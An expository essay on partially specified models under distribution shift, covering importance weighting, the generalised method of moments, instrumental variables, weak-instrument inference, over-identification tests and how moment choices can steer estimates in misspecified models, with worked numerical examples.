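# Partially specified models under distribution shift: moment conditions, robust optimisation and decision rules from econometrics

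## What it means to specify a model only in part

A machine-learning model is trained on one body of data and then used on another. A hospital may train a diagnostic model on last year's patients and use it on next year's, or on patients in another city. Statisticians describe each body of data by a probability distribution and call a difference between the two distributions *distribution shift*, or *drift* if it happens over time. Most guarantees for a trained model no longer hold when the distribution shifts. One response is to use a *partially specified model*, in which the designer assumes a few features of the distribution, such as an average or an independence, and leaves the rest open. Any guarantee then depends only on those features. Econometricians developed the idea for economies that they could not describe in full. In 2016 a group of AI researchers proposed it for machine learning,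 but doubted whether it would work outside simple settings.

### Expected loss and the kinds of shift

Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the output to predict, usually called the label. Following Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, let $p_0$ be the training distribution and $p^*$ the distribution in deployment. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each error, for instance the squared difference between prediction and truth. What matters to the user of a model $f$ is its expected loss in deployment,

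$$R^*(f) = E_{p^*}[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

Training minimises an average over examples from $p_0$. If $p_0$ and $p^*$ are the same, that average is an unbiased estimate of $R^*$. If they differ, more training data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its bias. Amodei and colleagues consider the common case, in which the designer has many labelled examples from $p_0$ and few or none from $p^*$.

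A joint distribution factors in two ways, as $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x|y)$, and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes while $p(y|x)$, the distribution of the label given the input, stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in age or background, although the same symptoms point to the same disease. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the input causes the label.

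In *label shift* the frequencies $p(y)$ change and $p(x|y)$ stays the same. Suppose that 90% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, as do 10% of people without the disease. When 1% of patients have the disease, the probability of disease given the symptom is 8%. In an epidemic that affects 20% of patients, it is 69%. Because $p(y|x)$ has changed, a model fitted before the epidemic will give probabilities that are far too low.

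*Concept shift* is a change in the relation $p(y|x)$. In the purest case, the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example in which a task has two labels and their probabilities are swapped at every input, so a model that does well before the swap does badly after it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift because no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation it is supposed to learn.

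Real shifts are rarely just covariate shift or just label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that each alone is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses shifts that combine them. In tabular data about people and traffic, the hard kind of shift, a change in $p(y|x)$, seems to dominate. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in one place or year, tested them in another, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to the inputs and a part due to $p(y|x)$. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs, and in 87% of these, $p(y|x)$ accounted for over half of the fall. One of their income classifiers scored 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for English-language ability raised the scores to 81.8% and 79.7%, so a good deal of what looks like concept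 shift may come from a missing input. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect the problem to be milder for images and text, where the pixels or words usually contain most of what determines the label.

### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift there is a direct correction, *importance weighting*, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000. Multiply the loss on each training example by the ratio $r(x) = p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. An input twice as common in deployment as in training then counts twice, and

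$$E_{p_0}[r(x)\,\ell(f(x), y)] = R^*(f),$$

because $r(x)\,p_0(x)\,p(y|x) = p^*(x)\,p(y|x)$. The designer can estimate $r$ from unlabelled inputs alone.

The weighted average can have high variance because a few training examples with huge weights can determine its value. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) relates both the variance of the weighted loss and the effective sample size to the second moment $E_{p_0}[r^2]$. In large samples, $n$ weighted examples give about as much information as $n/E_{p_0}[r^2]$ ordinary ones. If one input has a standard normal distribution in training and its mean then moves by $m$ standard deviations, the second moment is $e^{m^2}$, which is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation, 55 for two and about 8,100 for three. These factors multiply across independent inputs, so a shift of half a standard deviation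 in each of 100 inputs gives $e^{25}$, about 70 billion. If the mean stays the same and the variance doubles, the second moment is infinite. Amodei and colleagues had this variance problem in mind when they wrote that the method works only if $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close together.

Liu, Fan and colleagues point out that much of the theory assumes bounded weights, or unbounded weights that are known exactly, and that practice often violates both assumptions. Their method first compares $p^*$ with a mixture of $p^*$ and $p_0$, which keeps the ratio bounded, then cuts off large values and converts the result back into ordinary weights. The cut-off lowers the variance but introduces some bias. No weighting scheme helps with inputs that never occur in training, because there are no examples of them to reweight.

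### A straight line that survives a shift, and one that does not

A model family is *well-specified* if one of its members is the true relation between input and label, and *misspecified* if none is. This matters under covariate shift because the same member of a well-specified family is best for every distribution of inputs, so the designer can ignore the importance weights. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, is then as good as any method up to a constant factor. In linear regression with $n$ training examples and $d$ standard normal inputs, if the mean of the inputs then shifts by a vector $\alpha$ and their variance becomes $\sigma^2$, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to $(\|\alpha\|^2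 + \sigma^2 d)/n$. With one input and unchanged variance, a shift of three standard deviations therefore raises the need for data roughly tenfold, while the second moment of the importance weights for the same shift is about 8,100.

A correct model family is very valuable, but it is unclear whether anyone can count on having one. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. Amodei and colleagues had earlier been less sure, because even if the family contains every computer program, a finite sample only allows learning among programs up to some length, and describing nature may require a longer one. The theorem also requires training data that determine the parameters. A family that contains every smooth curve surely contains the true one, but examples with $x$ between 0 and 1 do not determine the curve between 1 and 2. The argument from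 expressiveness is therefore weakest where the deployment inputs are new.

Partial specification starts from the other end. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a linear regression, $y = w \cdot x + v$, in which the designer assumes only that the noise $v$ averages zero at every value of the input: $E[v|x] = 0$. The noise may be skewed, and its spread may depend on $x$. To see what this buys, try any other coefficients $u$. The error is $(w-u)\cdot x + v$, and its average square is

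$$E[((w-u)\cdot x)^2] + 2\,E[((w-u)\cdot x)\,v] + E[v^2].$$

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero at each fixed $x$. The last term does not contain $u$. The first is never negative and is zero at $u = w$. These steps do not depend on how the inputs are distributed or on the shape of the noise, so the same $w$ is best under every distribution of $x$ for which the condition holds. The errors may still grow after a shift if the noise is larger at the new inputs, but no other coefficients would do better. Recovering $w$ from data also requires training inputs that vary in every direction.

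Now suppose that $y = x^2$, without noise, and the designer fits a straight line with an intercept. The least-squares line is $x - 1/6$ for $x$ uniform on $[0,1]$ and $3x - 13/6$ for $x$ uniform on $[1,2]$. The slope triples although the relation between $x$ and $y$ stays the same. At $x = 2$ the first line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The first line's mean squared error is 1/180 on $[0,1]$, where it was fitted, and 241/180 on $[1,2]$.

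The assumption that failed is that the noise averages zero at *every* $x$. We can write $y = x - 1/6 + v$ with $v = x^2 - x + 1/6$, and on $[0,1]$ this $v$ averages zero overall and is uncorrelated with $x$. Least squares guarantees those two properties for any data. But the average of $v$ at a given $x$ is 1/6 at $x = 0$, −1/12 at $x = 1/2$, and 13/6 at $x = 2$. Only the stronger condition, zero at every $x$, carries over to new inputs. A partially specified model can therefore be misspecified too, because leaving the noise distribution unspecified doesn't protect against a wrong assumption about its average at each $x$.

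Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) proved in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that, in general, among distributions with the same average of $y$ given $x$, the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that average is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends this to other kinds of regression and treats a model as well-specified when its fitted parameters do not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Buja and colleagues also warn that a wrong model can look correct over a narrow range of inputs. On $[0,1]$, for example, the line above is off by at most 1/6, and moderate noise would hide that error in a training set of ordinary size.

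Importance weighting can correct a misspecified model's fit if the training and deployment inputs overlap. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts Shimodaira's point that weights matter when the model is misspecified, as when a linear model is fitted to a quadratic truth. Suppose the truth is $x^2$. If training covers $[0,2]$ evenly and deployment covers only $[1,2]$, the unweighted line is $2x - 2/3$. The weighted fit is $3x - 13/6$, which is the best line for deployment but discards half the training data. If training covers only $[0,1]$, no weights would help.

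### The proposal of 2016 and its open question

The phrase "partially specified" comes from econometrics. In his Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, Lars Peter Hansen (2013) described a long tradition of "doing something without having to do everything". For example, an economist might specify how investors value a future payoff, using one equation that links today's price to tomorrow's return, and leave the rest of the economy unspecified. Estimates based on that equation don't depend on assumptions about the rest of the economy, but they can still be wrong if the equation is wrong. Hansen's generalised method of moments estimates parameters from assumptions of this kind.

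*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought partially specified models into research on accidents with AI systems. Its main concern about distribution shift was silent failure, in which a system performs badly on new data while its confidence stays high. For that reason, it objected to covariate shift as a foundation. Covariate shift assumes that $p(y|x)$ stays the same, which is a strong assumption and one the paper also called "untestable". Unlabelled deployment data reveal only $p^*(x)$, and covariate shift is compatible with any $p^*(x)$. The inputs can be exactly the same whether the relation between $x$ and $y$ has held or reversed.

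*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for silent failures in models that make predictions from tables. The alarm needs no deployment labels, but it has the same blind spot. Its bound on false alarms covers any batch whose inputs follow the training distribution, so a change confined to the labels sets off the alarm no more often than that bound allows.

Data can refute some other assumptions. Under label shift with two classes, for example, the deployment inputs must be a mixture of two distributions already seen in training. Unlabelled data can show that this is false but cannot confirm it. Amodei and colleagues considered such assumptions typically more testable for this reason. They added that methods which model the whole distribution of inputs tend to be even more fragile when the model is wrong.

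They described their proposal using the software engineering idea of a contract, which states what a component guarantees and under which conditions. Most machine-learning systems come with an implicit contract that they will perform well if the training and deployment distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely true. A partially specified model would come with a weaker contract, requiring the two distributions to match only in the features that the model specifies. In the regression example, the condition $E[v|x] = 0$ has to hold with the same $w$ in both distributions, and everything else may change. They listed instrumental variables among the available tools, along with methods that estimate a model's error without labels.

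A weak contract usually leaves many distributions possible. The *ambiguity set* is the family of distributions a designer wants protection against, and the *worst-case risk* is the largest expected loss over that family. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the decision that minimises this risk. For example, suppose we know only that a noiseless curve passes through 1 at $x = 1$ and rises with a slope between 0 and 4. Its value at $x = 2$ then lies between 1 and 5, so predicting 3 limits the squared error to 4.

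That prediction is safer but vaguer than the line's 1.83. Amodei and colleagues called the approach promising but underdeveloped in machine learning, and asked whether partially specified models are "fundamentally constrained to simple situations and/or conservative predictions". Answering this requires knowing whether anyone can state, and preferably check, suitable assumptions for a system whose inputs are images or text, where no one can write down an equation like $y = w \cdot x + v$. It also requires knowing whether assumptions weak enough to be credible still narrow the possibilities enough to make the resulting decision useful.

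## Estimating parameters from moment conditions alone

A *moment condition* is an assumption that the average of some function of the data and the parameters equals a known value, usually zero. The regression condition $E[v|x] = 0$ is a strong form of moment condition because it has to hold at every $x$. The standard way to estimate parameters from such conditions is the *generalised method of moments* (GMM). Hansen (1982) developed its general theory in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*. Maximum likelihood, by contrast, needs a distribution for all the data. Hall (2009), in *Generalized Method of Moments*, points out that economic theory often implies some moment conditions but not a distribution. A researcher who makes up a distribution to get a likelihood may get an estimate that stays wrong however much data they collect.

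### An instrument, in numbers

Suppose that $y = 2x + u$, where $x$ is schooling, $y$ is the wage and $u$ stands for everything else that affects wages, such as ability. All variables have mean zero, and $x$ and $u$ have variance 1. Able people tend to stay in school longer, so $\text{cov}(x,u) = 0.3$. Least squares then gives the slope

$$\frac{\text{cov}(x,y)}{\text{var}(x)} = \frac{2 \cdot 1 + 0.3}{1} = 2.3.$$

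The extra 0.3 is the effect of ability, which least squares attributes to schooling. More data will not remove this error, because least squares imposes the moment condition $E[x(y - \theta x)] = 0$, which is false at the true value $\theta = 2$.

An *instrument* is a variable that moves the input but is unrelated to the unobserved causes of the outcome. A well-known candidate for schooling is whether a person grew up near a college. Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, works through this case with data on 3,010 young American men. Let $z$ be an instrument with variance 1, $\text{cov}(z,x) = 0.5$ and $\text{cov}(z,u) = 0$. Then $\text{cov}(z,y) = 2 \cdot 0.5 + 0 = 1$, and

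$$\frac{\text{cov}(z,y)}{\text{cov}(z,x)} = \frac{1}{0.5} = 2.$$

The condition is now $E[z(y - \theta x)] = 0$, which is true at $\theta = 2$. It costs some precision. With 1,000 observations the standard error is about 0.063, against 0.030 for least squares. But least squares is precise about the wrong number: its 95% interval runs from 2.24 to 2.36. (For predicting wages from schooling among the same people, 2.3 is still the better slope, though a shift that changes $\text{cov}(x,u)$ can reverse this.)

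### From conditions to an estimate

In general there are $q$ functions, collected in a vector $g(\text{data}, \theta)$, and $p$ unknown parameters in $\theta$. The researcher assumes that $E[g(\text{data}, \theta)] = 0$ at the true $\theta$ and at no other value, which requires $q$ to be at least $p$. GMM replaces the expectation with the sample average $\bar g(\theta)$. If $q = p$, it usually suffices to solve $\bar g(\theta) = 0$. If $q$ is larger, sampling noise means that no $\theta$ sets every average to zero, and GMM minimises a weighted squared distance from zero,

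$$Q(\theta) = \bar g(\theta)'\, W\, \bar g(\theta),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights.

Suppose the schooling example has a second instrument $w$, also with variance 1 and unrelated to $z$ and $u$. In 1,000 observations, the average of $zx$ is 0.5, of $zy$ 1.03, of $wx$ 0.25 and of $wy$ 0.46. Used alone, $z$ would give a slope of 2.06 and $w$ a slope of 1.84. The two sample averages that should be zero are $1.03 - 0.5\,\theta$ and $0.46 - 0.25\,\theta$. With equal weights, the sum of their squares is smallest at $\theta = 2.016$. This is closer to 2.06 than to 1.84 because $z$ moves $x$ more than $w$ does.

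Hansen showed that, in large samples, the estimate is most precise when $W = S^{-1}$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of $\sqrt{n}\,\bar g$ at the true parameters. This choice gives noisier conditions less weight. If the condition for $w$ had four times the variance of the condition for $z$, it would get a quarter of the weight and the estimate would be 2.047. Since $S$ depends on the unknown $\theta$, researchers usually work in two steps. They estimate $\theta$ with arbitrary weights, use that estimate to compute $S$, and estimate $\theta$ again with the new weights. According to Hall, repeating the cycle often makes the large-sample formulas considerably more accurate in samples of ordinary size.

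Standard errors come from the same ingredients. Let $G$ be the matrix of derivatives of $E[g]$ with respect to $\theta$. With the best weights, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,(G' S^{-1} G)^{-1}.$$

The estimate is precise if the averages change sharply with $\theta$ and vary little from sample to sample. In the example, $G = (-0.5, -0.25)'$ and $S$ is the identity matrix, so the standard error is $\sqrt{3.2/1000} = 0.057$, slightly smaller than with $z$ alone.

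GMM does not require $u$ to have a normal distribution or any other named distribution. Hansen's theory does assume that the data are stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that their distribution stays the same over time and that averages over long periods converge. The standard theory therefore does not cover a distribution that drifts while the data are being collected.

### Spare conditions as a test

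Two conditions and one parameter leave one condition to spare. At $\theta = 2.016$ the two averages are 0.022 and −0.044. The *over-identification test*, or J test, measures whether such leftovers are too large to be noise:

$$J = n\,\bar g(\hat\theta)'\, S^{-1}\, \bar g(\hat\theta) = 1000\,(0.022^2 + 0.044^2) = 2.42.$$

If all the conditions are true, $J$ has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $q - p$ degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, $J$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test does not reject the conditions on these data. The same averages from 2,000 observations would give 4.84, and the test would reject them. When there are no spare conditions ($q = p$), $J$ is zero whatever the data, so it cannot be used to test the conditions.

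A pass means that the conditions are consistent with each other, but they can all imply the same wrong answer. If $\text{cov}(z,u)$ were 0.05 and $\text{cov}(w,u)$ were 0.025, both instruments would give a slope of 2.1, and the test would not detect the error even with unlimited data. *A note on the (in)consistency of the test of overidentifying restrictions* (2012) characterises the false conditions that the test misses in this way. Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions*, go further and argue that the test gives little information about whether the conditions are valid. That seems fair for two instruments of the same kind, such as distances to two types of college, but it may be too harsh for instruments of very different origin, which would give the same error only by coincidence.

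The J test has another weakness that is probably more serious for a system that faces drift. Hall reports that the test has no power to detect small changes in the parameters over time. Suppose the true slope is 1.9 in the first half of the data and 2.1 in the second. At $\theta = 2$ the errors of the two halves cancel in the average of $z(y - \theta x)$ for every instrument $z$ whose covariance with $x$ is the same in both halves. The moment conditions for these instruments therefore all hold at $\theta = 2$, although the slope is not 2 in either half. Hall recommends separate tests of stability.

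### One equation out of an economy

The application that made GMM famous concerns asset prices. An investor can consume a little less today, buy an asset and consume the proceeds next period. If the investor has chosen well, doing slightly more or less of this brings no gain. With a standard utility function, it follows that

$$E_t\!\left[\beta \left(\frac{c_{t+1}}{c_t}\right)^{-\gamma} R_{t+1}\right] = 1,$$

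where $c$ is consumption, $R$ is the payoff per unit invested, $\beta$ measures patience and $\gamma$ aversion to risk. $E_t$ is the average given everything the investor knows at time $t$. With $\beta = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 2$, a dollar that arrives after consumption has grown by 2% counts as 0.95 today, and one that arrives after a 2% fall counts as 1.03. Assets that pay off in bad times are worth more.

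The researcher does not know what the investor knows, and GMM makes this harmless. The expression in brackets, minus 1, averages zero given all the investor's information. It must then still average zero after multiplication by any variable $z_t$ that was part of that information:

$$E\!\left[z_t\left(\beta \left(\frac{c_{t+1}}{c_t}\right)^{-\gamma} R_{t+1} - 1\right)\right] = 0.$$

Using the constant 1 and last period's return as $z_t$ gives two conditions for the two unknowns. Adding assets or past variables gives more conditions than unknowns.

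Hansen and Singleton (1982), in *Generalized Instrumental Variables Estimation of Nonlinear Rational Expectations Models*, estimated investors' preferences in this way without solving for the equilibrium of the whole economy. Hansen calls this "doing something without having to do everything". Cochrane (2013), in *Lars Hansen's Nobel*, shows what can go wrong when researchers estimate a complete model instead. A simple complete model of income and consumption implies that surprises in the two are perfectly correlated. They never are in real data, so maximum likelihood rejects the model because of a detail that nobody believed. A researcher can instead test only the part that matters, such as whether changes in consumption are unpredictable.

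Moment conditions can still leave a parameter poorly determined. *The Hansen Singleton analysis* (2021), a set of lecture notes, applies the two conditions above to 122 quarters of Norwegian data. The estimate of $\beta$ is 1.001. The estimate of risk aversion translates to $\gamma = -6.1$ with a standard error of 12.2, so a 95% interval runs from about −30 to 18, which includes both risk-loving and strongly risk-averse investors. Because there are as many parameters as conditions, the data cannot be used to test the equation.

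With American data and several assets, there were more moment conditions than parameters, and the model did badly. Cochrane recounts that only a huge $\gamma$ could explain the gap between the returns on stocks and bonds, and that such a $\gamma$ did not fit the level of interest rates. In the Minneapolis Fed interview *Lars Peter Hansen* (2015), Hansen recalled that the aim had been to obtain parameters for use in bigger models, but that the work exposed problems with the models instead. Such a rejection doesn't show whether the fault lies in the utility function, the consumption data or the assumption that investors forecast correctly.

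### Anderson and Rubin's estimator, and weak instruments

The idea of estimating one equation and leaving the others unspecified is older than GMM. Economists often describe a market by several equations, such as one for supply and one for demand. Anderson and Rubin (1949), in *Estimation of the Parameters of a Single Equation in a Complete System*, showed how to estimate a single linear equation if some of its coefficients are known to be zero. For example, if weather affects the supply of fish but has a zero coefficient in the demand equation, it can serve as an instrument for the price. Their method is now known as limited-information maximum likelihood (LIML), because its likelihood uses the chosen equation and an unrestricted regression on the instruments, but no theory of the other equations. They derived it for normally distributed errors, and their sequel, *The Asymptotic Properties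 of Estimates of the Parameters of a Single Equation*, proved that its large-sample behaviour does not depend on normality.

The more common method, *two-stage least squares*, regresses $x$ on the instruments and then regresses $y$ on the fitted values of $x$. Londschien's guide explains how it differs from LIML. For a candidate slope $\theta$, the residual $y - \theta x$ has a part that the instruments predict and a part that they do not. Two-stage least squares minimises the size of the predicted part, while LIML minimises the ratio of the predicted part to the unpredicted part. With one input and one instrument, both can make the predicted part zero, so both give 2 in the schooling example. With several strong instruments, their estimates differ slightly in any one sample but have the same large-sample variance.

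Two-stage least squares and LIML give different estimates when instruments are *weak*, meaning barely related to $x$. The regression of $x$ on many weak instruments mostly fits noise, and some of that noise is related to $u$. The second stage then brings back the bias that the instruments were supposed to remove. With as many instruments as observations, the fitted values equal $x$ itself and two-stage least squares gives 2.3. LIML corrects for much of this bias. Staiger and Stock, in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, re-examined a famous estimate of the return to education. Least squares gave 6%, and two-stage least squares with many instruments gave nearly the same figure. LIML, and two-stage least squares with fewer instruments, gave 8% to 10%.

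LIML's distribution has such heavy tails that it has no finite mean or variance, so an occasional estimate will be far from the true value. *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) therefore compares medians in its simulations. LIML's median error was negligible in samples of 200 or more across the correlations between $x$ and $u$ tested, while that of two-stage least squares grew in proportion to the correlation.

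A popular rule accepts an instrument if the F statistic from regressing $x$ on it exceeds 10. This is supposed to keep the bias below a tenth of the least-squares bias, or below 0.03 in the example. Keane and Neal, in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, consider the rule too lenient. The worst estimates look the most precise, because the standard error of two-stage least squares tends to be too small in the samples where the estimate is closest to the biased least-squares value.

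Anderson and Rubin also supplied a safer way to express uncertainty, which is to test, for each possible slope $\theta$, whether $y - \theta x$ is unrelated to the instruments, and to keep every $\theta$ that passes. With 1,000 observations that exactly reproduce the covariances of the schooling example, this set runs from 1.87 to 2.12, almost the same as the usual interval. If $\text{cov}(z,x)$ is reduced from 0.5 to 0.05, the usual interval becomes 0.76 to 3.24, which looks wide but usable, while the Anderson–Rubin set contains every real number. The usual interval is narrower only because its formula is derived by assuming a strong instrument.

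Weak instruments also make the J test unreliable. This matters for the consumption model, where past macroeconomic variables are plausible instruments but predict the next quarter poorly. In the simulations in *Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (Lane and Windmeijer, 2025), the J test often rejected true conditions far too frequently when instruments were weak and the spread of the errors varied. A version based on LIML usually did better. On two published datasets, both tests accepted the conditions when instruments were strong. With weaker instruments, J rejected often, while the LIML version rejected about as often as expected if the conditions were true. Lane and Windmeijer conclude that invalid instruments are unlikely to explain why published estimates of consumers' response to interest rates disagree so much. Some of the model's rejections may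 therefore be errors of the test, but this does not explain the implausibly large $\gamma$.

### Conditions that hold at every value of the instrument

The condition $E[zu] = 0$ is enough for a slope but not for a flexible relation $y = f(x) + u$. For that, researchers assume a *conditional* moment condition,

$$E[y - f(x) \mid z] = 0 \quad \text{at every } z.$$

An error can meet the weaker condition and fail the conditional one, as with the straight line fitted to a curve. For example, this happens when $u = z^2 - 1$ and $z$ is standard normal. The conditional version is equivalent to $E[h(z)(y - f(x))] = 0$ for every well-behaved function $h$, so it amounts to infinitely many ordinary conditions. Estimating a neural network $f$ with many parameters requires more of these conditions than anyone can list by hand.

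One solution is to learn $h$ as well. DeepGMM, an estimator from 2019, uses one network to represent $f$ and a second to find the function $h$ whose condition $f$ violates most. Training then adjusts $f$ to reduce that violation. How well the second network finds such functions limits the quality of the result.

A more modest approach, *double machine learning*, keeps one interpretable slope and uses machine learning for the rest. Suppose wages also depend, in some unknown way, on a long list of background variables. The researcher uses flexible models to predict $y$, $x$ and $z$ from these variables, subtracts the predictions to obtain $\tilde y$, $\tilde x$ and $\tilde z$, and estimates the slope $\theta$ from the single condition $E[\tilde z(\tilde y - \theta \tilde x)] = 0$. Each prediction comes from a model fitted to other observations, so that overfitting does not bias the estimate.

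*Weak-Instrument Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning* (2026) combines this with the Anderson–Rubin idea. For each candidate $t$ it computes $\psi_i = \tilde z_i(\tilde y_i - t\,\tilde x_i)$ and, with one instrument, compares $(\sum_i \psi_i)^2 / \sum_i \psi_i^2$ with the chi-squared threshold of 3.84. The false-rejection rate is correct in large samples whether the instrument is strong or weak, under conditions that include sufficiently accurate predictions. The paper extends the theorem to clustered data, such as pupils in schools, where the researcher has to split the data by school so that pupils from the same school are not used both to train the predictors and to test the slope. Machine learning does not make a weak instrument stronger. *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Data with Instrumental Variables* (2026), which treats repeated observations of the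 same units, warns that the resulting confidence sets are usually unbounded when instruments are weak enough.

Flexible prediction can also test the conditional moment condition. If $y - \theta x$ averages zero at every $z$, no algorithm should be able to predict it from $z$ better than chance on fresh data. *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models* (2025) uses this fact to build a test. The test would detect the example $u = z^2 - 1$, which the condition $E[zu] = 0$ does not rule out. It needs no spare instruments, because one instrument supplies many functions $h(z)$. In an extension to weak instruments, the values of $\theta$ that pass the test form a confidence set.

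These methods can handle many background variables and relations of unknown shape, which is progress on scale. But someone still has to name a variable that affects the outcome only through the input. There are debatable candidates when the input is schooling, but it is hard to think of one when the input is the pixels of an X-ray.

### What carries over to a new distribution

Suppose we apply the schooling estimate in a city where able people leave school early, so that $\text{cov}(x,u)$ is −0.3. If $y = 2x + u$ still describes how wages are determined, one more unit of schooling still raises the wage by 2. We don't need an instrument in the new city, because $z$ was necessary only for the estimation. However, the average wage of people with schooling $x$ is $2x + E[u|x]$, and the condition $E[zu] = 0$ does not determine $E[u|x]$. Hansen's equation has the same limits. It gives a price when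 combined with forecasts of consumption and payoffs from elsewhere, but Hansen notes that the equation alone typically does not determine how the economy evolves.

The stronger condition $E[u|x] = 0$ fixes the average outcome at each $x$, but it doesn't give a predictive distribution. For example, the average of $y$ at $x = 1$ is 2. Suppose that harm occurs if $y$ exceeds 5. If $u$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, harm never occurs. If $u$ is 9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, its average is also zero, but harm occurs one time in ten. Harm could even be almost certain, if rare, very large negative values of $u$ balanced frequent values just above 3. The moment condition alone therefore allows any probability of harm from zero to just under one.

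## When the assumed conditions are wrong or too few

A researcher who estimates a model from moment conditions has to choose which features of the data the model should match. This choice affects only the precision of the estimate if the model is correct, but it can determine the estimate itself if the model is wrong.

### Choosing the moments to get the answer

Suppose a model treats two tosses of a coin as independent, each with probability $\theta$ of heads, but in reality the two tosses tend to land the same way. No heads come up in 40% of pairs, one in 20% and two in 40%. It would be reasonable to estimate $\theta$ by matching the average number of heads, the share of pairs with two heads or the share with none, but each gives a different value. Matching the average gives $\theta = 0.5$. Matching the share with two heads gives $\theta^2 = 0.4$, so $\theta = 0.63$, and matching the share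 with none gives $(1-\theta)^2 = 0.4$, so $\theta = 0.37$.

Suppose someone wants the answer to be 0.8. They score each pair 1 for two heads, −2 for one and 0 for none. The average score in the data is $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. In the model it is $\theta^2 - 4\theta(1-\theta) = \theta(5\theta - 4)$, which is zero only at $\theta = 0.8$ and $\theta = 0$. The data include heads, so $\theta$ cannot be 0, and matching the average score gives 0.8.

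Andrews and Sanders (2026), in *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching*, prove that this trick works very generally. Under mild conditions, if the model is wrong, a researcher who knows the true distribution can make any parameter value the unique solution. Let $p$ be the true density and $p_t$ the model's density at the target value. The researcher starts with any function $f$ of the data. Its average under $p$ usually differs from its average under $p_t$, so the researcher subtracts a multiple of the density ratio:

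$$g(x) = f(x) - b\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_t(x)} - 1\right).$$

The term in brackets averages zero under $p_t$ and more than zero under $p$, so some value of $b$ removes the gap exactly. Other parameter values may also match a single function $g$, but adding finitely many functions of the same kind excludes them. All these conditions hold exactly at the target, so there is no violation for the over-identification test to detect.

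Such contrived conditions often still give fairly precise estimates. The most precise choice takes the *score*, the derivative of the log-likelihood that maximum likelihood sets to zero on average, and removes the part aligned with the density ratio. This multiplies the variance by at most $1/(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the share of the discrepancy between model and truth that the score captures. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, standard errors rise by about 5% at most.

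Andrews and Sanders tried this on a model of firms that sell several products and pay a fixed cost whenever they change prices. The model has two parameters, the number of products and a threshold that determines when the firm resets its prices. When they first matched ordinary features of the price changes, such as quantiles and averages of their powers, the estimates already varied far more than would be expected from the confidence intervals. They then constructed moments for 12 target values, combining two to five products with three thresholds, and the estimates landed close to the targets. Compared with maximum likelihood at the same parameter values, standard errors were 0.2% to 39% larger for the number of products (median 9.7%) and 3.4% to 214% larger for the threshold (median 17.2%). A suspicious reader could therefore detect the manipulation from the standard errors for only some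 targets.

A reader would probably question a score like the one in the coin example, but the estimates from ordinary powers and quantiles are more worrying because an honest researcher could have chosen any of them. Andrews and Sanders add that AI coding tools have made it much easier to search through such choices.

### Different estimators estimate different things

In the coin example, 0.5 is the right answer for predicting how often heads comes up, and 0.63 for predicting how often both tosses are heads. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, make this point about misspecified models in general. When the model is correct, two estimators converge to the same number, though one may be more precise. When it is wrong, they usually converge to different numbers, so calling one more efficient no longer makes sense.

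This holds even if everyone uses the same moment conditions, because GMM also needs weights. Andrews and colleagues examined 36 papers that the *American Economic Review* published between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 22 had more conditions than parameters, and 14 of the 22 reported no estimate with the efficient weights. Only three reported a J test. Some papers weighted all conditions equally, but the effect of equal weighting depends on the units. For example, measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes the effective weights.

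Andrews and colleagues found that the J statistic also measures how far a researcher can move an estimate by accepting more variance. If the misspecification is about as large as the sampling noise, a researcher who accepts a variance of $1+\tau^2$ times the minimum can obtain any estimate within $\tau\sqrt{J}$ standard errors of the efficient one. In the schooling example with two instruments, the efficient estimate was 2.016 with a standard error of 0.057, and $J$ was 2.42. Using only the instrument $z$ raises the variance by a quarter, so $\tau = 0.5$ and the estimate can move by up to $0.5 \times 1.56 \times 0.057 = 0.044$. The estimate from $z$ alone was 2.06, which matches this limit.

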